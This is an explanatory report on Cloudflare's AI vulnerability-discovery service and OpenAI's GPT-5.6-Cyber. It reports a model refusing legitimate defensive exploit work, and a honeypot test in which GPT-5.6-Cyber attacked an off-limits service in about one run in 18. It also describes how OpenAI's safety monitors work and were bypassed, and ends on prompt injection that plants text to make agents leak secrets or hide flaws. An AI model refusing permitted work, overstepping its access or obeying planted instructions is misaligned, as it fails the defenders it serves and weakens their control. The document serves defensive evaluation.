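# Cloudflare's use of GPT-5.6-Cyber to find and fix software vulnerabilities

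## What Cloudflare launched in September 2026

Cloudflare is an American company whose worldwide network of servers sits between websites and their visitors. On 3 September 2026 it opened early access to Vulnerability Discovery and Remediation, a service in which AI models from OpenAI search a customer's source code for security flaws. The customer receives a ranked list of flaws, each with a patch that fixes the code. Some also come with a firewall rule that can block attacks until developers ship the patch. One of the models is GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work and offers only to approved defenders.

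Cloudflare is offering the service only to invited customers on its Enterprise plan, according to its press release (Cloudflare, 2026). In the launch post on the company's blog, *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense*, Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues write that each engagement starts with a single application, whose code the customer authorises Cloudflare to investigate. Cloudflare disclosed no price and gave no timeline beyond early access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare taps OpenAI’s cyber models to find and block code flaws* (2026).

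### The basic concepts

When someone visits a website that uses Cloudflare, their request goes first to Cloudflare's network, which inspects it and then answers it, blocks it or passes it on to the site's own server. All of a customer's web traffic takes this path, according to the company profile in Zawya's *Cloudflare highlights emerging risks and realities of frontier AI models*. Cloudflare can therefore see which parts of an application people use and stop a request before it reaches the application, neither of which an ordinary code scanner can do.

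A web application firewall (WAF) filters requests using rules that describe what to block. A rule can name a route, which is a path and method on which the application accepts requests. In an online shop, for example, POST /orders might be the route for submitting a new order. The edge of a network like Cloudflare's is its outer servers. An edge rule is a custom WAF rule on those servers that blocks requests that could reach a particular flaw that hasn't been patched yet.

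Some customers run their programs on Cloudflare's machines through Cloudflare Workers. Cloudflare can retrieve the latest version of these programs and match each one to the routes it serves. When an application runs on servers elsewhere and only its traffic passes through Cloudflare's network, Cloudflare can't see the code until the customer gives it access.

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an attacker do something they should not be able to do, such as read another shopper's orders. A publicly disclosed flaw in a product usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. More than 460 organisations could assign these numbers in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA* (2025). The US standards agency NIST lists the entries in a public repository that covers both software and hardware flaws, according to its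 *National Vulnerability Database*. One entry on NIST's *NVD Dashboard*, CVE-2026-10143, concerns kafka-python, a library for exchanging messages between programs. In versions before 2.3.2, a malicious server could freeze a program using the library by sending an excessively large number during login. The flaw's severity score is 7.5 out of 10, which counts as high but is below the critical threshold of 9.0.

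An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in repeated steps, using tools to open files or run commands, reading the results and choosing what to do next. The model's context window limits how much text it can hold at a time. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an account of tests on the company's own code, estimates that a single agent session usefully covers perhaps a tenth of one percent of a hundred-thousand-line repository before that window fills. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, therefore splits the search into many narrow tasks and gives each to an agent. It also stores the results, limits the agents' tools and runs checks.

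Customers get all this through Managed Defense, a paid service in which Cloudflare's analysts monitor and respond to threats around the clock. The contract promises a response in under 30 minutes, according to Mboizi (2026) in *Cloudflare and CrowdStrike Bring AI Agents Into the Cyber Defense Fight*. That promise covers incidents, and Cloudflare has given no comparable figure for how long a code investigation takes.

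### The workflow from traffic to patch

According to Sanderson and colleagues, an investigation begins with a snapshot of the customer's traffic that shows which routes are active, how busy they are and what security events surround them. A reconnaissance agent maps those routes to the code that handles them, and hunter agents search that code for flaws. Traffic can guide the search, but each finding must rest on evidence in the source code. After validation, each finding gets an initial risk rating based only on the code, and heavy traffic or signs of probing can raise it. The service proposes a code patch for each of these findings, and also an edge rule where the evidence supports one. Checks that run outside the model test both proposals, and Cloudflare's staff review the output. The customer decides what to deploy, and the models cannot apply a patch or a rule themselves. The harness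 runs on Cloudflare's systems and sends its prompts to the models on OpenAI's servers.

The launch post gives an example of the output, an "HTTP method override bypass". In this flaw, a request arrives under one method, such as POST, but carries an instruction to treat it as another, such as DELETE, so it passes a check that looks only at the first method. The harness matches the flaw to its production route, uses the traffic there to set its priority, and drafts a rule that covers only requests able to reach the faulty code. The rule can reduce exposure while engineers review the patch.

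### Four thousand findings and no order to fix them in

Sanderson and colleagues open with a hypothetical security team whose scanner has just reported 4,000 new vulnerabilities, 78 of them critical. Sorting by severity narrows the list to about 2 percent of its size, but it doesn't show the team which of the 78 to fix first. Some may be in code that the company never deployed. Others may be behind a rule that already blocks the attack, or on a route that nobody visits, while one is on a busy route that attackers probed yesterday. The scanner can't distinguish these cases because it reads only code. Cloudflare's case for the service is that its network has the missing information.

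To show that the number of reported vulnerabilities is growing, Cloudflare cites the National Vulnerability Database, which lists 60,475 entries by September 2026, compared with 48,185 in all of 2025. Other counts support the 2025 figure. The Stack reports the same number from an analysis by Jerry Gamblin of Cisco, and jericho.blog's *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean* (2026) gives 48,175. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) gives monthly counts that add up to 47,801 for 2025, drawn from the CVE Program's official records, which are the source of the database's entries.

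The same records contain 56,913 entries for January to August 2026. At September's rate of about 500 a day, the total would have been near 58,400 on the day of the launch. Cloudflare's number is about 2,000 higher, a difference of between 3 and 4 percent. Counts taken directly from the database tend to be slightly higher than Epoch AI's. For July 2026, Poleg's *Software vulnerabilities published per month* gives 9,919, obtained from NIST's data interface, while Epoch AI has 9,757. Cloudflare's figure was therefore about right at launch, but by 21 November the year's total had passed 100,000.

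Software did not necessarily become twice as dangerous, because a CVE count measures reporting, as Poleg points out. It changes with how many people are looking for flaws, how many organisations may assign CVE numbers and how readily they file. A flaw published in August may have been in the code for years. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, attributed almost all of the unexpected growth up to April to two organisations that had sharply increased their reporting. Some entries are not distinct flaws; jericho.blog counts 4,000 or more of these for 2025, by comparison with a commercial database. Known attacks have grown far less than CVE entries. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, and SOCRadar's *CVE trends* (2026) counts about 19 additions a month over three years. In August 2026 there were 30 additions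 and more than 12,000 new CVEs. The catalogue can list only exploitation that someone has noticed, so it understates the danger, though hardly by enough to account for the gap.

Still, the rise is more than paperwork. Epoch AI counted 365 critical entries in August 2025 and 1,814 in August 2026, a fivefold increase, while the total grew three and a half times. Defenders also get less official help with each entry. NIST used to try to analyse every CVE and add details such as severity scores and product lists. Since 15 April 2026 it has prioritised entries that meet certain criteria, because submissions had grown by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025 and its staff could not keep up (NIST, 2026). This is better evidence for Cloudflare's argument about prioritising than the raw total is.

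The national count shows how busy security teams are, but it can't be used to estimate how many flaws a customer's own code contains. The CVE Program indexes publicly disclosed flaws, mostly in products that many organisations share. Cloudflare's agents search one customer's application, and if the customer quietly fixes a flaw they find there, it will normally never receive a CVE number.

### From internal tests to a customer service

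Cloudflare first tried the method on its own code. On 18 May 2026, it described using Mythos Preview, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, on more than fifty of its repositories. Its engineers concluded that many narrow tasks worked better than a single broad one, and that assigning a second agent to disprove the first agent's findings removed much of the noise. They also argued that faster patching would not be enough, and that companies needed defences in front of the application to keep attackers from reaching a bug. Cloudflare promised to say more about what this meant for customers, and the edge rules in the September service fit that argument closely.

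On 18 June, Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) described the internal system in detail. The harness is designed so that models are interchangeable. Cloudflare's engineers wrote that recent events had strengthened the case for this design, because developers who built tightly around a single model had since lost access to it or seen a more capable one emerge. Sanderson and colleagues call this internal system one pillar of the new service, alongside the inventory of routes and the WAF.

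On 22 June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced a partner programme that let security companies build GPT-5.5, with special access for defensive work, into their own products. Cloudflare was among the 28 firms whose logos appeared in the announcement. The partners' customers would benefit from the model without getting direct access to it, and the September service works the same way. On 10 August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber as a version of the general model GPT-5.6 Sol with further training for specialised security tasks and fewer refusals. OpenAI also split access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers general models with fewer safeguards, and Daybreak Red covers the specialised security models, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. Cloudflare launched its service 24 days after that announcement through the Daybreak Defense Network,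 OpenAI's channel for bringing these models into tools that security teams already use.

### "Automated" and "semi-automated"

Cloudflare described the service differently to general and technical audiences. In the press release, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, spoke of moving to "an automated approach", and the company promised in the opening paragraph that organisations could "automatically block attacks at the edge". Some coverage adopted this language, such as the subheading of Mboizi's article, which describes Cloudflare using the model "to automate vulnerability discovery and remediation". Sanderson and colleagues, writing for a technical audience, call the investigation "semi-automated".

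The second description fits the workflow better. Software does the mapping, hunts for vulnerabilities and drafts fixes. People authorise the code at the start, inspect the output before the customer sees it, and decide at the end whether anything changes. Cloudflare states in the press release that no patch or rule takes effect without explicit human approval. The launch post is less strict about edge rules, which Cloudflare deploys for customers who have authorised the service to defend their site. Neither document makes clear whether a customer approves each rule or gives one permission that also covers later rules, so a prospective customer should settle this before signing.

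### The position in December 2026

Three months after the launch, the service is still in invitation-only early access, and Cloudflare has announced neither a general release nor a price. Techzine's *Cloudflare addresses vulnerabilities with AI service* noted both omissions the day after the launch. In November, Cloudflare started a separate product, Zero Wire, a free public feed of short briefings on critical vulnerabilities. Zero Wire does not examine code, and IT-Administrator's *Nachrichtenticker für kritische Schwachstellen* describes it as open to both customers and non-customers.

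Cloudflare has not announced that it changed models. In its launch documents, it names GPT-5.6-Cyber for reconnaissance, hunting and validation, and otherwise refers to "OpenAI Daybreak models" without listing them. Because the internal harness was designed to make models swappable, outsiders might not notice a switch, so a customer comparing two investigations should ask which model ran in each.

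Cloudflare has published no customer results, including the number of confirmed flaws, the rate of false positives (findings that are not real vulnerabilities) or the time from discovery to patch. Its detailed figures come from scans of its own repositories, where its engineers knew the code and could tune the harness to it over months.

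## Choosing GPT-5.6-Cyber or another model

The main reason to choose GPT-5.6-Cyber is that it refuses far fewer security requests than a general model. But GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber from, scored higher in OpenAI's own tests at finding and reporting flaws in a repository.

### Why defenders want fewer refusals

The surest way to check that a reported flaw isn't a false positive is to trigger it. A tester does this with a proof of concept, which is a small piece of code or a single request that sets off the flaw. An exploit also uses the flaw to gain something, such as the ability to run commands on someone else's server. A prompt asking an AI model for either one looks much the same whether it comes from a developer checking an online shop or a criminal planning to attack it. AI companies therefore train their models to refuse many such prompts, and the models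 refuse some honest users too.

In May, Cloudflare reported that Mythos Preview had found and confirmed several serious memory bugs in one codebase and then refused to write a demonstration exploit. Many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. Other OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in summer 2026. Responders there could not use frontier models while they dealt with the incident, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*.

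A refusal is also easy to miss in an automated investigation. If the harness records it as "nothing found", code that no agent examined will appear to have no vulnerabilities. Whoever runs the investigation should log refusals separately and count them.

### Refusals in the model and safeguards around it

OpenAI limits what its general models will do for attackers by training them to decline and by running separate software that monitors the conversation and can block an answer. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that family of models, describes the software. A fast classifier decides whether a message concerns a sensitive field such as cybersecurity. If it does, a second model checks the answer against a list of prohibited kinds of help and blocks it if it matches. For Sol, OpenAI added detectors that read the numbers the model computes internally as it writes and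 pause the answer for a check when they find signs that harmful text is coming.

OpenAI can switch off the software around the model for a customer it has approved, but it can remove a refusal learned in training only by training the model further.

Without special access, a user may ask GPT-5.6 for help with debugging or with a vulnerability search that a person directs. The safeguards block large-scale vulnerability research by agents and the development of exploit chains, which combine several flaws into one attack. In May, Cloudflare's internal harness typically ran about fifty hunters at once, each able to compile and run proofs of concept. The safeguards would probably block a company that copied this design on an ordinary account, even when it was searching its own code.

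### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI's two access tiers correspond to these two kinds of limit. Daybreak Blue removes the safeguards around the models but not their trained refusals. The models in Daybreak Red have fewer of those refusals.

OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Blue. The uses it lists for that tier include vulnerability discovery, secure code review and patch validation, which cover most of what Cloudflare's service does. Red is for teams whose authorised work includes advanced vulnerability research, exploit development or red teaming (attacking a system with its owner's permission to test its defences).

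The same access conditions apply to both tiers. OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, sets account security requirements, monitors use, restricts it to approved purposes and requires applicants to make formal legal declarations. Since 1 September 2026, every individual account has also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that confirms a login. In November, OpenAI began requiring by default that requests to GPT-6 Cyber, the successor model, come from approved networks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Both measures make a stolen password less useful, which matters more when the account gives access to a model that will help with almost anything.

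Approval for Red did not guarantee access to GPT-5.6-Cyber until 5 November, when OpenAI opened the model to all Red customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. A company that builds its own harness needs to apply, but Cloudflare's customers don't.

### The completion rate

OpenAI's most widely quoted result for GPT-5.6-Cyber comes from an internal test called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. The test measures how often a model responds to requests for advanced security work, such as developing exploit chains, bypassing authentication (getting past a login) and escalating privileges (turning a limited account into a powerful one). GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent of the requests, compared with 57.3 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Sol completed 1.5 percent with its usual safeguards and 2.0 percent under Daybreak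 Blue.

Turning off the surrounding safeguards changed Sol's result by only half a point, so nearly all the refusals on these requests came from training. A team that needs this kind of help will get little of it from Blue.

OpenAI chose requests from the categories that general models are most likely to refuse, so the result doesn't mean that Sol under Blue refuses 98 percent of defensive work. One published example asks for a complete tool that gets around the prompts of macOS Keychain, where Apple computers store passwords, and decrypts Chrome's cookies. Few people reviewing an online shop's code would need such a tool. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered the request, while Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber refused.

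A completion rate also measures a model's willingness to answer, not its skill. A model could score 100 percent by answering every request with code that doesn't work. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* similarly describes the main change as one of compliance rather than raw intelligence.

### Tests of skill

The results on skill are mixed. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6-Cyber with Sol on four tests, running each model at its highest publicly available level of reasoning.

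| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-5.6-Cyber compared with Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into an exploit that runs the attacker's code | Better |
| Zero-day evaluation (internal) | Search the current release of an open-source project, prove the most serious flaw it can and describe its severity accurately | Better |
| Vulnerability Discovery and Report Writing (internal) | Find serious flaws in a repository that contains a known one, prove them and report them well | Worse |
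| ExploitBench, 300 turns | Develop a flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine into a full exploit | Worse, with more tokens used |
| ExploitBench, 600 turns | The same task with twice as many steps | The gap narrows |

GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length than Sol, so it uses more tokens, the small pieces of text in which AI companies measure a model's reading and writing. Infosecurity Magazine reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed OpenAI's other models on every task, but OpenAI's account contradicts this.

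According to OpenAI's system card, ExploitGym contains 869 challenges, of which 502 come from programs written in C or C++, 181 from V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and 186 from the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The model receives a description of the flaw and a proof of concept that triggers it. To succeed, its exploit must retrieve a secret value that it has no permission to read, and an AI judge must confirm that it used the intended flaw. There is no partial credit. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1 percent in figures that OpenAI released in November, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), so it failed about two thirds of the time even when given a description of the flaw.

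ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8 and leaves more of the engine's defences switched on. Graders give credit for each of 16 steps towards a full exploit, so a model can score well without completing an attack.

For a service like Cloudflare's, the discovery and reporting test is the most relevant of the four because it starts with a repository and an open-ended instruction to find flaws. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6-Cyber's lower score to reports that are sometimes shorter and less detailed. If that is right, the model may find as much as Sol but describe it less well. OpenAI published no separate scores for finding and reporting, so outsiders can't check this. A harness can partly correct for weak reports. Cloudflare's internal system requires each report to follow a fixed structure, and the agent that writes it must fix any errors before submitting it. This ensures that the report has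 the required fields, but not that their contents are good.

### The Chrome flaw and other discoveries

OpenAI also used GPT-5.6-Cyber to look for unknown flaws in real software. The model found two that an attacker could use together in V8, which turns JavaScript into fast machine code. V8's compiler leaves out safety checks that appear unnecessary. In CVE-2026-15903, the compiler wrongly skipped a check when converting values to integers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. If a program then used that number as a position in an array, the compiler could assume the position was inside the array and omit the bounds check. An attacker could then read or overwrite memory belonging to other objects and potentially run code inside Chrome's sandbox, which limits what a web page can do to the computer.

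V8 has its own barrier around the memory it uses. Getting past that barrier generally takes another flaw, and GPT-5.6-Cyber found one. OpenAI's researchers validated the findings and reported them to Google, which fixed CVE-2026-15903. Jungco (2026) reports in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* that the flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

OpenAI lists further discoveries without naming the products:

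- At least five vulnerabilities in a popular mobile operating system, including a chain that lets an untrusted app gain higher privileges.
- Three critical vulnerabilities in a popular database, one of which lets an attacker run code remotely.
- More than 400 vulnerabilities in a popular operating system kernel that can lead to privilege escalation.

OpenAI withheld the names because it was still working with maintainers on disclosure and fixes. That is normal practice, but it leaves the Chrome flaw as the only item in the August announcement whose details outsiders can look up. OpenAI also quotes Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, who says the model needed less than a day for some tasks that its predecessors had failed to solve over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. SpecterOps had early access and is one of OpenAI's partners, so his account draws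 on direct experience of the model but is not independent.

### Do browser and kernel tests matter for a web application?

Most of these results concern memory errors. Programs written in C and C++ manage memory directly, so a mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite data that should be out of reach. Much of the skill tested in ExploitGym and ExploitBench is turning such a mistake into control of the machine. A typical company web application uses a language that manages memory automatically, so its flaws are more often logic errors, like the method override bypass in Cloudflare's example or a missing check that lets one shopper read another's orders. A tester can often prove such a flaw with one or two web requests.

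GPT-5.6-Cyber's lead on ExploitGym is therefore weak evidence that it will review a web application better than Sol. Some of the ability should carry over, since both kinds of work involve following data through a large codebase and testing one hypothesis after another. But Sol did better on the discovery and reporting test, which is the closest to reviewing an application.

OpenAI tests its models on CVE-Bench, which is built from real web applications. It ran the GPT-5.6 family on 34 of the 40 challenges and found the models slightly better than earlier generations. The August announcement did not include a CVE-Bench result for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The test's set-up was also nearly the reverse of Cloudflare's, because OpenAI withheld the source code and the model had to probe the application from outside.

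Later results suggest that specialised training can help with web flaws. kv.by's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* reports that in another test without source code, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3 percent of the vulnerabilities in a set of web applications, against 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra, the general model OpenAI built it from. In a test of exploits against business software such as GitLab and Jenkins, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent of the tasks, while Astra under Daybreak Blue refused them all.

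Sol under Daybreak Blue is a reasonable first choice for searching code, writing reports and checking patches, and it's easier to justify to whoever approves the risk. GPT-5.6-Cyber is worth the stricter access when the harness has to prove that an attack works, particularly one that gets past a login or combines several flaws. A team with both can use Sol for the search and switch to GPT-5.6-Cyber only when Sol refuses.

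Some researchers object that this puts too much under the stricter access requirements. *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report in which they say the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download open-weight models and remove the guardrails. The 2.0 percent completion rate supports the complaint for exploits. The complaint is less convincing for ordinary code review, which OpenAI explicitly offers under Blue.

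### Risks of a model that refuses less

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide how dangerous a model's abilities are and what protections it needs. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automatically finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. The Critical level includes models that can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-defended, real-world systems without human help. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High. The model improved on Sol at some of the tasks OpenAI trained it for, but not by enough to reach Critical.

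The rating covers what the model can do and gives little information about how well it follows instructions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted in coding tasks, though it still did so rarely. A system card for GPT-5.6-Cyber could show whether the extra training changed this. In August, OpenAI promised to publish one "at a later date", but it does not appear to have done so by early December.

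OpenAI's ExploitGym Honeypot test, whose results came out with GPT-5.6-Cyber's successor, GPT-6 Cyber, places a service within the model's reach that it has no permission to attack. Without added safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51 percent of runs, or about one in 18, according to International Business Times. The figure for GPT-6 Cyber was 0.07 percent. OpenAI designed the test to provoke violations, so the rate in ordinary code review may well be lower. Still, 5.51 percent is high enough that a team using GPT-5.6-Cyber should rely on technical barriers, not the model's compliance, to keep it away from production systems.

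The safeguards around the general models don't stop all misuse either. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 80.6 percent of the high-risk cybersecurity cases. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found ways to bypass GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing and expected further testing to find more.

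This gives defenders less reason to treat refusals as protection. Attackers may get around refusals that slow down honest teams. Under Daybreak Red, OpenAI relies more on verifying users' identities and monitoring their activity, which helps only if approved users keep their accounts secure. Goller told Infosecurity Magazine that a model's guardrails should never control a company's defences.

### Keeping the option to change models

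Cloudflare's tests give two reasons not to depend on a single model. When its engineers ran other frontier models through the same harness as Mythos Preview, those models found a fair number of the same bugs but often stopped before combining them into a working attack. A buyer who needs only a list of flaws may therefore have more adequate models to choose from than one who needs proof of a complex attack. Mythos Preview was better at producing such proof, but its refusals were inconsistent, and it could refuse one task yet complete an equivalent one. A team can try a refused task again on a second model. Cloudflare also recommends using a different model to check findings.

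A security team can lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to its quality. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Security teams that relied on them lost access for 19 days. The Next Web reports that around 100 security researchers signed an open letter against the restriction on one of the models, Fable 5, arguing that it deprived defenders of the best tools without removing any real risk. This kind of intervention can also affect OpenAI's customers. When Sol first came out in June, only 20 government-approved partners could use it.

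Changing models takes preparation. Cloudflare adapted its harness to the strengths of Mythos Preview, and instructions that suit one model may work poorly with another. A replacement will also refuse different tasks and write different reports. A team should get a backup model approved before it is needed and test it on code with known flaws.

### Newer models by December 2026

GPT-5.6-Cyber is no longer OpenAI's strongest security model. On 7 August, three days before announcing it, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a general model then in development. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day Cloudflare launched its service. Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber, which is also rated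 Critical, followed on 5 November. Its announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, came with a system card, but GPT-5.6-Cyber's did not.

GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 percent on ExploitGym, about one and a half times GPT-5.6-Cyber's score. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla classified as high severity. It also produced working exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for Sol under similar conditions, according to kv.by. TechCrunch reported that the kernel project cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per exploited vulnerability. GPT-6 Cyber completed 96 percent of requests to build exploits and 97 percent of requests for authorised red teaming, according to Newsbricks' *OpenAI Introduces GPT-6 Cyber for Security Testing* (2026). Willingness to carry out such requests had less room to improve, so most of the improvement over GPT-5.6-Cyber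 is in skill and respect for boundaries.

At launch, only selected Red customers could use GPT-6 Cyber, with the rest to get access over the following weeks. Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, offers Mythos 5 to a vetted group of defenders. A team that can get access to GPT-6 Cyber should prefer it to GPT-5.6-Cyber, mainly because the newer model attacked the forbidden service much less often. It is still unclear how the Cyber models compare with Sol or Astra for plain code review, and a team would learn more from a trial on its own code than from the published scores.

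## Setting the scope, the data and the tools of an investigation

A customer that joins Vulnerability Discovery and Remediation has to decide what Cloudflare may read, where that material may go and what the agents may do with it. Cloudflare has publicly described the general arrangement but left out some important details, such as how long anyone keeps the code. The customer should settle these details before the first scan.

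### What the customer authorises

According to Sanderson and colleagues, the customer gives Cloudflare read access to the code of one application, the inventory of web routes, the relevant WAF controls and, where available, logs from Cloudflare Workers. The customer decides separately whether to permit any changes.

The inventory is part of a Cloudflare product called Web Assets and lists operations. Each operation combines a method, a hostname pattern and a path pattern, so an online shop's pages for shoes, hats and jackets count as one operation. Cloudflare discovers operations from the traffic through its network. Customers can also add them by hand or upload a machine-readable description of their API, the interface that other programs use. An operation with no traffic may be missing from the inventory, so a customer that has an up-to-date description should upload it first.

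The WAF controls show which attacks the customer already blocks. The Workers logs record what happened while a program ran, and they can include anything its developers chose to print, such as an email address or an access key. These logs are probably the most likely of these sources to expose personal data, and a customer worried about their contents should ask to leave them out.

"One application" also needs a precise definition, because applications share code. In June, Cloudflare wrote that it had found more bugs than one might expect by inspecting the interfaces between components. Its internal harness traces a flaw in a shared library to the other repositories that use it. A customer that authorises a single repository exposes less code but may miss flaws that involve more than one repository.

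A customer can authorise only what it has the right to test. OpenAI restricts Daybreak to systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test, so testing a contractor's code or another company's payment service may need the owner's consent. OpenAI also bars ordinary Daybreak users from extending their access to outside customers. Cloudflare can do so because it belongs to the partner programme that OpenAI describes in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). Partners in that programme agree the boundaries of each engagement with the customer.

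### How the code reaches the model

The data passes through both companies' systems:

1. Cloudflare takes a snapshot of the application's traffic and security events, and obtains the source code that the customer has authorised.
2. The harness, running on Cloudflare's systems, gathers the material for a narrow task. It removes what the investigation doesn't need and applies the redaction settings chosen for the engagement.
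3. The harness sends the prompt through AI Gateway, a Cloudflare product that relays requests to AI models and can log them.
4. The model runs on OpenAI's servers and returns an answer, which may request a tool call, such as opening another file or looking up the traffic on a route.
5. The harness checks the request against the investigation's access policy. If the policy allows the call, the harness carries it out and sends the result to the model by the same path.

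The code therefore leaves Cloudflare in many small pieces, which can add up to much of the application over a long investigation. A customer should therefore assume that OpenAI's servers may process any authorised code that redaction doesn't remove.

Cloudflare has not published a default list of what it redacts. Passwords, access keys and personal data are the obvious candidates, but removing too much can hide a flaw. A password written into source code is itself a vulnerability, and the model can't report it if the whole line is missing. Replacing only the password with a placeholder hides it but still lets the model detect the flaw. The customer should still change any real password found in the code.

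### Retention at OpenAI and Cloudflare

Neither company has published retention terms for this service. Their general product rules show where copies could remain unless Cloudflare has arranged different terms. The OpenAI entries come from OpenAI's API documentation, and the last row comes from Cloudflare's *Logging*.

| Possible copy | General default | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and answers | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law or protection from harm requires it | Special retention terms, which need OpenAI's approval |
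| Responses stored by OpenAI's Responses API, an interface for using GPT-5.6-Cyber | At least 30 days | Turning storage off, or Zero Data Retention |
| OpenAI's prompt cache, which holds encrypted data computed from a prompt | Up to 24 hours | Not stated |
| Cloudflare's AI Gateway logs, which can include prompts and answers | Logging is on | Turning off logging, or only the storage of prompts and answers |

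OpenAI does not train its models on API data unless the customer opts in. It also offers some API customers Zero Data Retention, which means it does not keep prompts or answers after processing a request. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company approved for Daybreak must request Zero Data Retention separately, and projects that have it generally also need Private Safety Processing.

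In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI explains that Private Safety Processing uses automated checks to look for misuse across related requests. OpenAI receives a limited warning, while the content stays in storage that the customer controls. Here the customer would be Cloudflare, so even with Zero Data Retention, copies of the code could remain in storage that Cloudflare controls.

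OpenAI may also withdraw Zero Data Retention from a particular customer's use of a model, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it. A vulnerability investigation produces a lot of text about breaking into software, which these classifiers could easily flag.

Cloudflare holds the OpenAI account, so its customers can't change these settings. They need Cloudflare to state the terms in writing, including the region where OpenAI processes the data if that matters to them. The terms should cover the findings as well as the code, because a list of unpatched flaws with working proofs of concept would save an attacker most of the work.

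### Limits on the agents' tools

A language model can only produce text, so an agent opens a file or runs a program by writing a request, which the harness can carry out or block. In Cloudflare's service, the harness logs each tool call and checks it against the investigation's access policy before running it. If a proposed patch or rule fails a check outside the model, the workflow stops before the proposal reaches the customer.

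These limits depend on the policy, which Cloudflare has not published. A policy that permits only listed files and actions is safer than one that lists only what is forbidden, because nobody can predict everything an agent will try. Some tools are also hard to check in advance. For example, a seemingly harmless command to run an application's tests may start any program in the repository.

Agents that run code therefore need a sandbox. In Cloudflare's internal system, hunters compile and attack small pieces of a program inside one. When the harness runs in Docker, a common tool for isolating programs, this sandbox starts only if the engineers switch off two of Docker's protections, seccomp and AppArmor. A team that copies the design should run it on a disposable virtual machine with no route to production, so that isolation doesn't depend on the weakened container. Cloudflare has not said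 whether hunters in the service it offers customers also run code.

An agent's access can also grow during an investigation. Cloudflare's internal agents use a "wishlist" to request tools they lack, such as a virtual machine or production configuration files. They had written to it 25,472 times across 128 repositories by June. Once a person supplies the missing item, the system runs the task again. This is useful, but granting a request changes the scope, so access to production files should require the same approval as the original access.

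### Prompt injection through code, logs and requests

Prompt injection works because a model receives both its instructions and the material it examines as text. Someone can plant an instruction in that material, and the model may follow it.

An attacker can reach Cloudflare's agents through code or traffic data. Anyone who contributes code to the application, including the author of an open-source library it uses, can write a comment that a hunter will read. Logs and request data are even more exposed, because any visitor to a website can choose some of the text in a request. Cloudflare's service differs from an ordinary scanner in using this traffic data, which gives strangers a possible way to influence it.

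Planted text could cause an agent to read a secret or send data elsewhere. It could also lead a hunter to treat vulnerable code as safe, and the only sign might be a missing finding.

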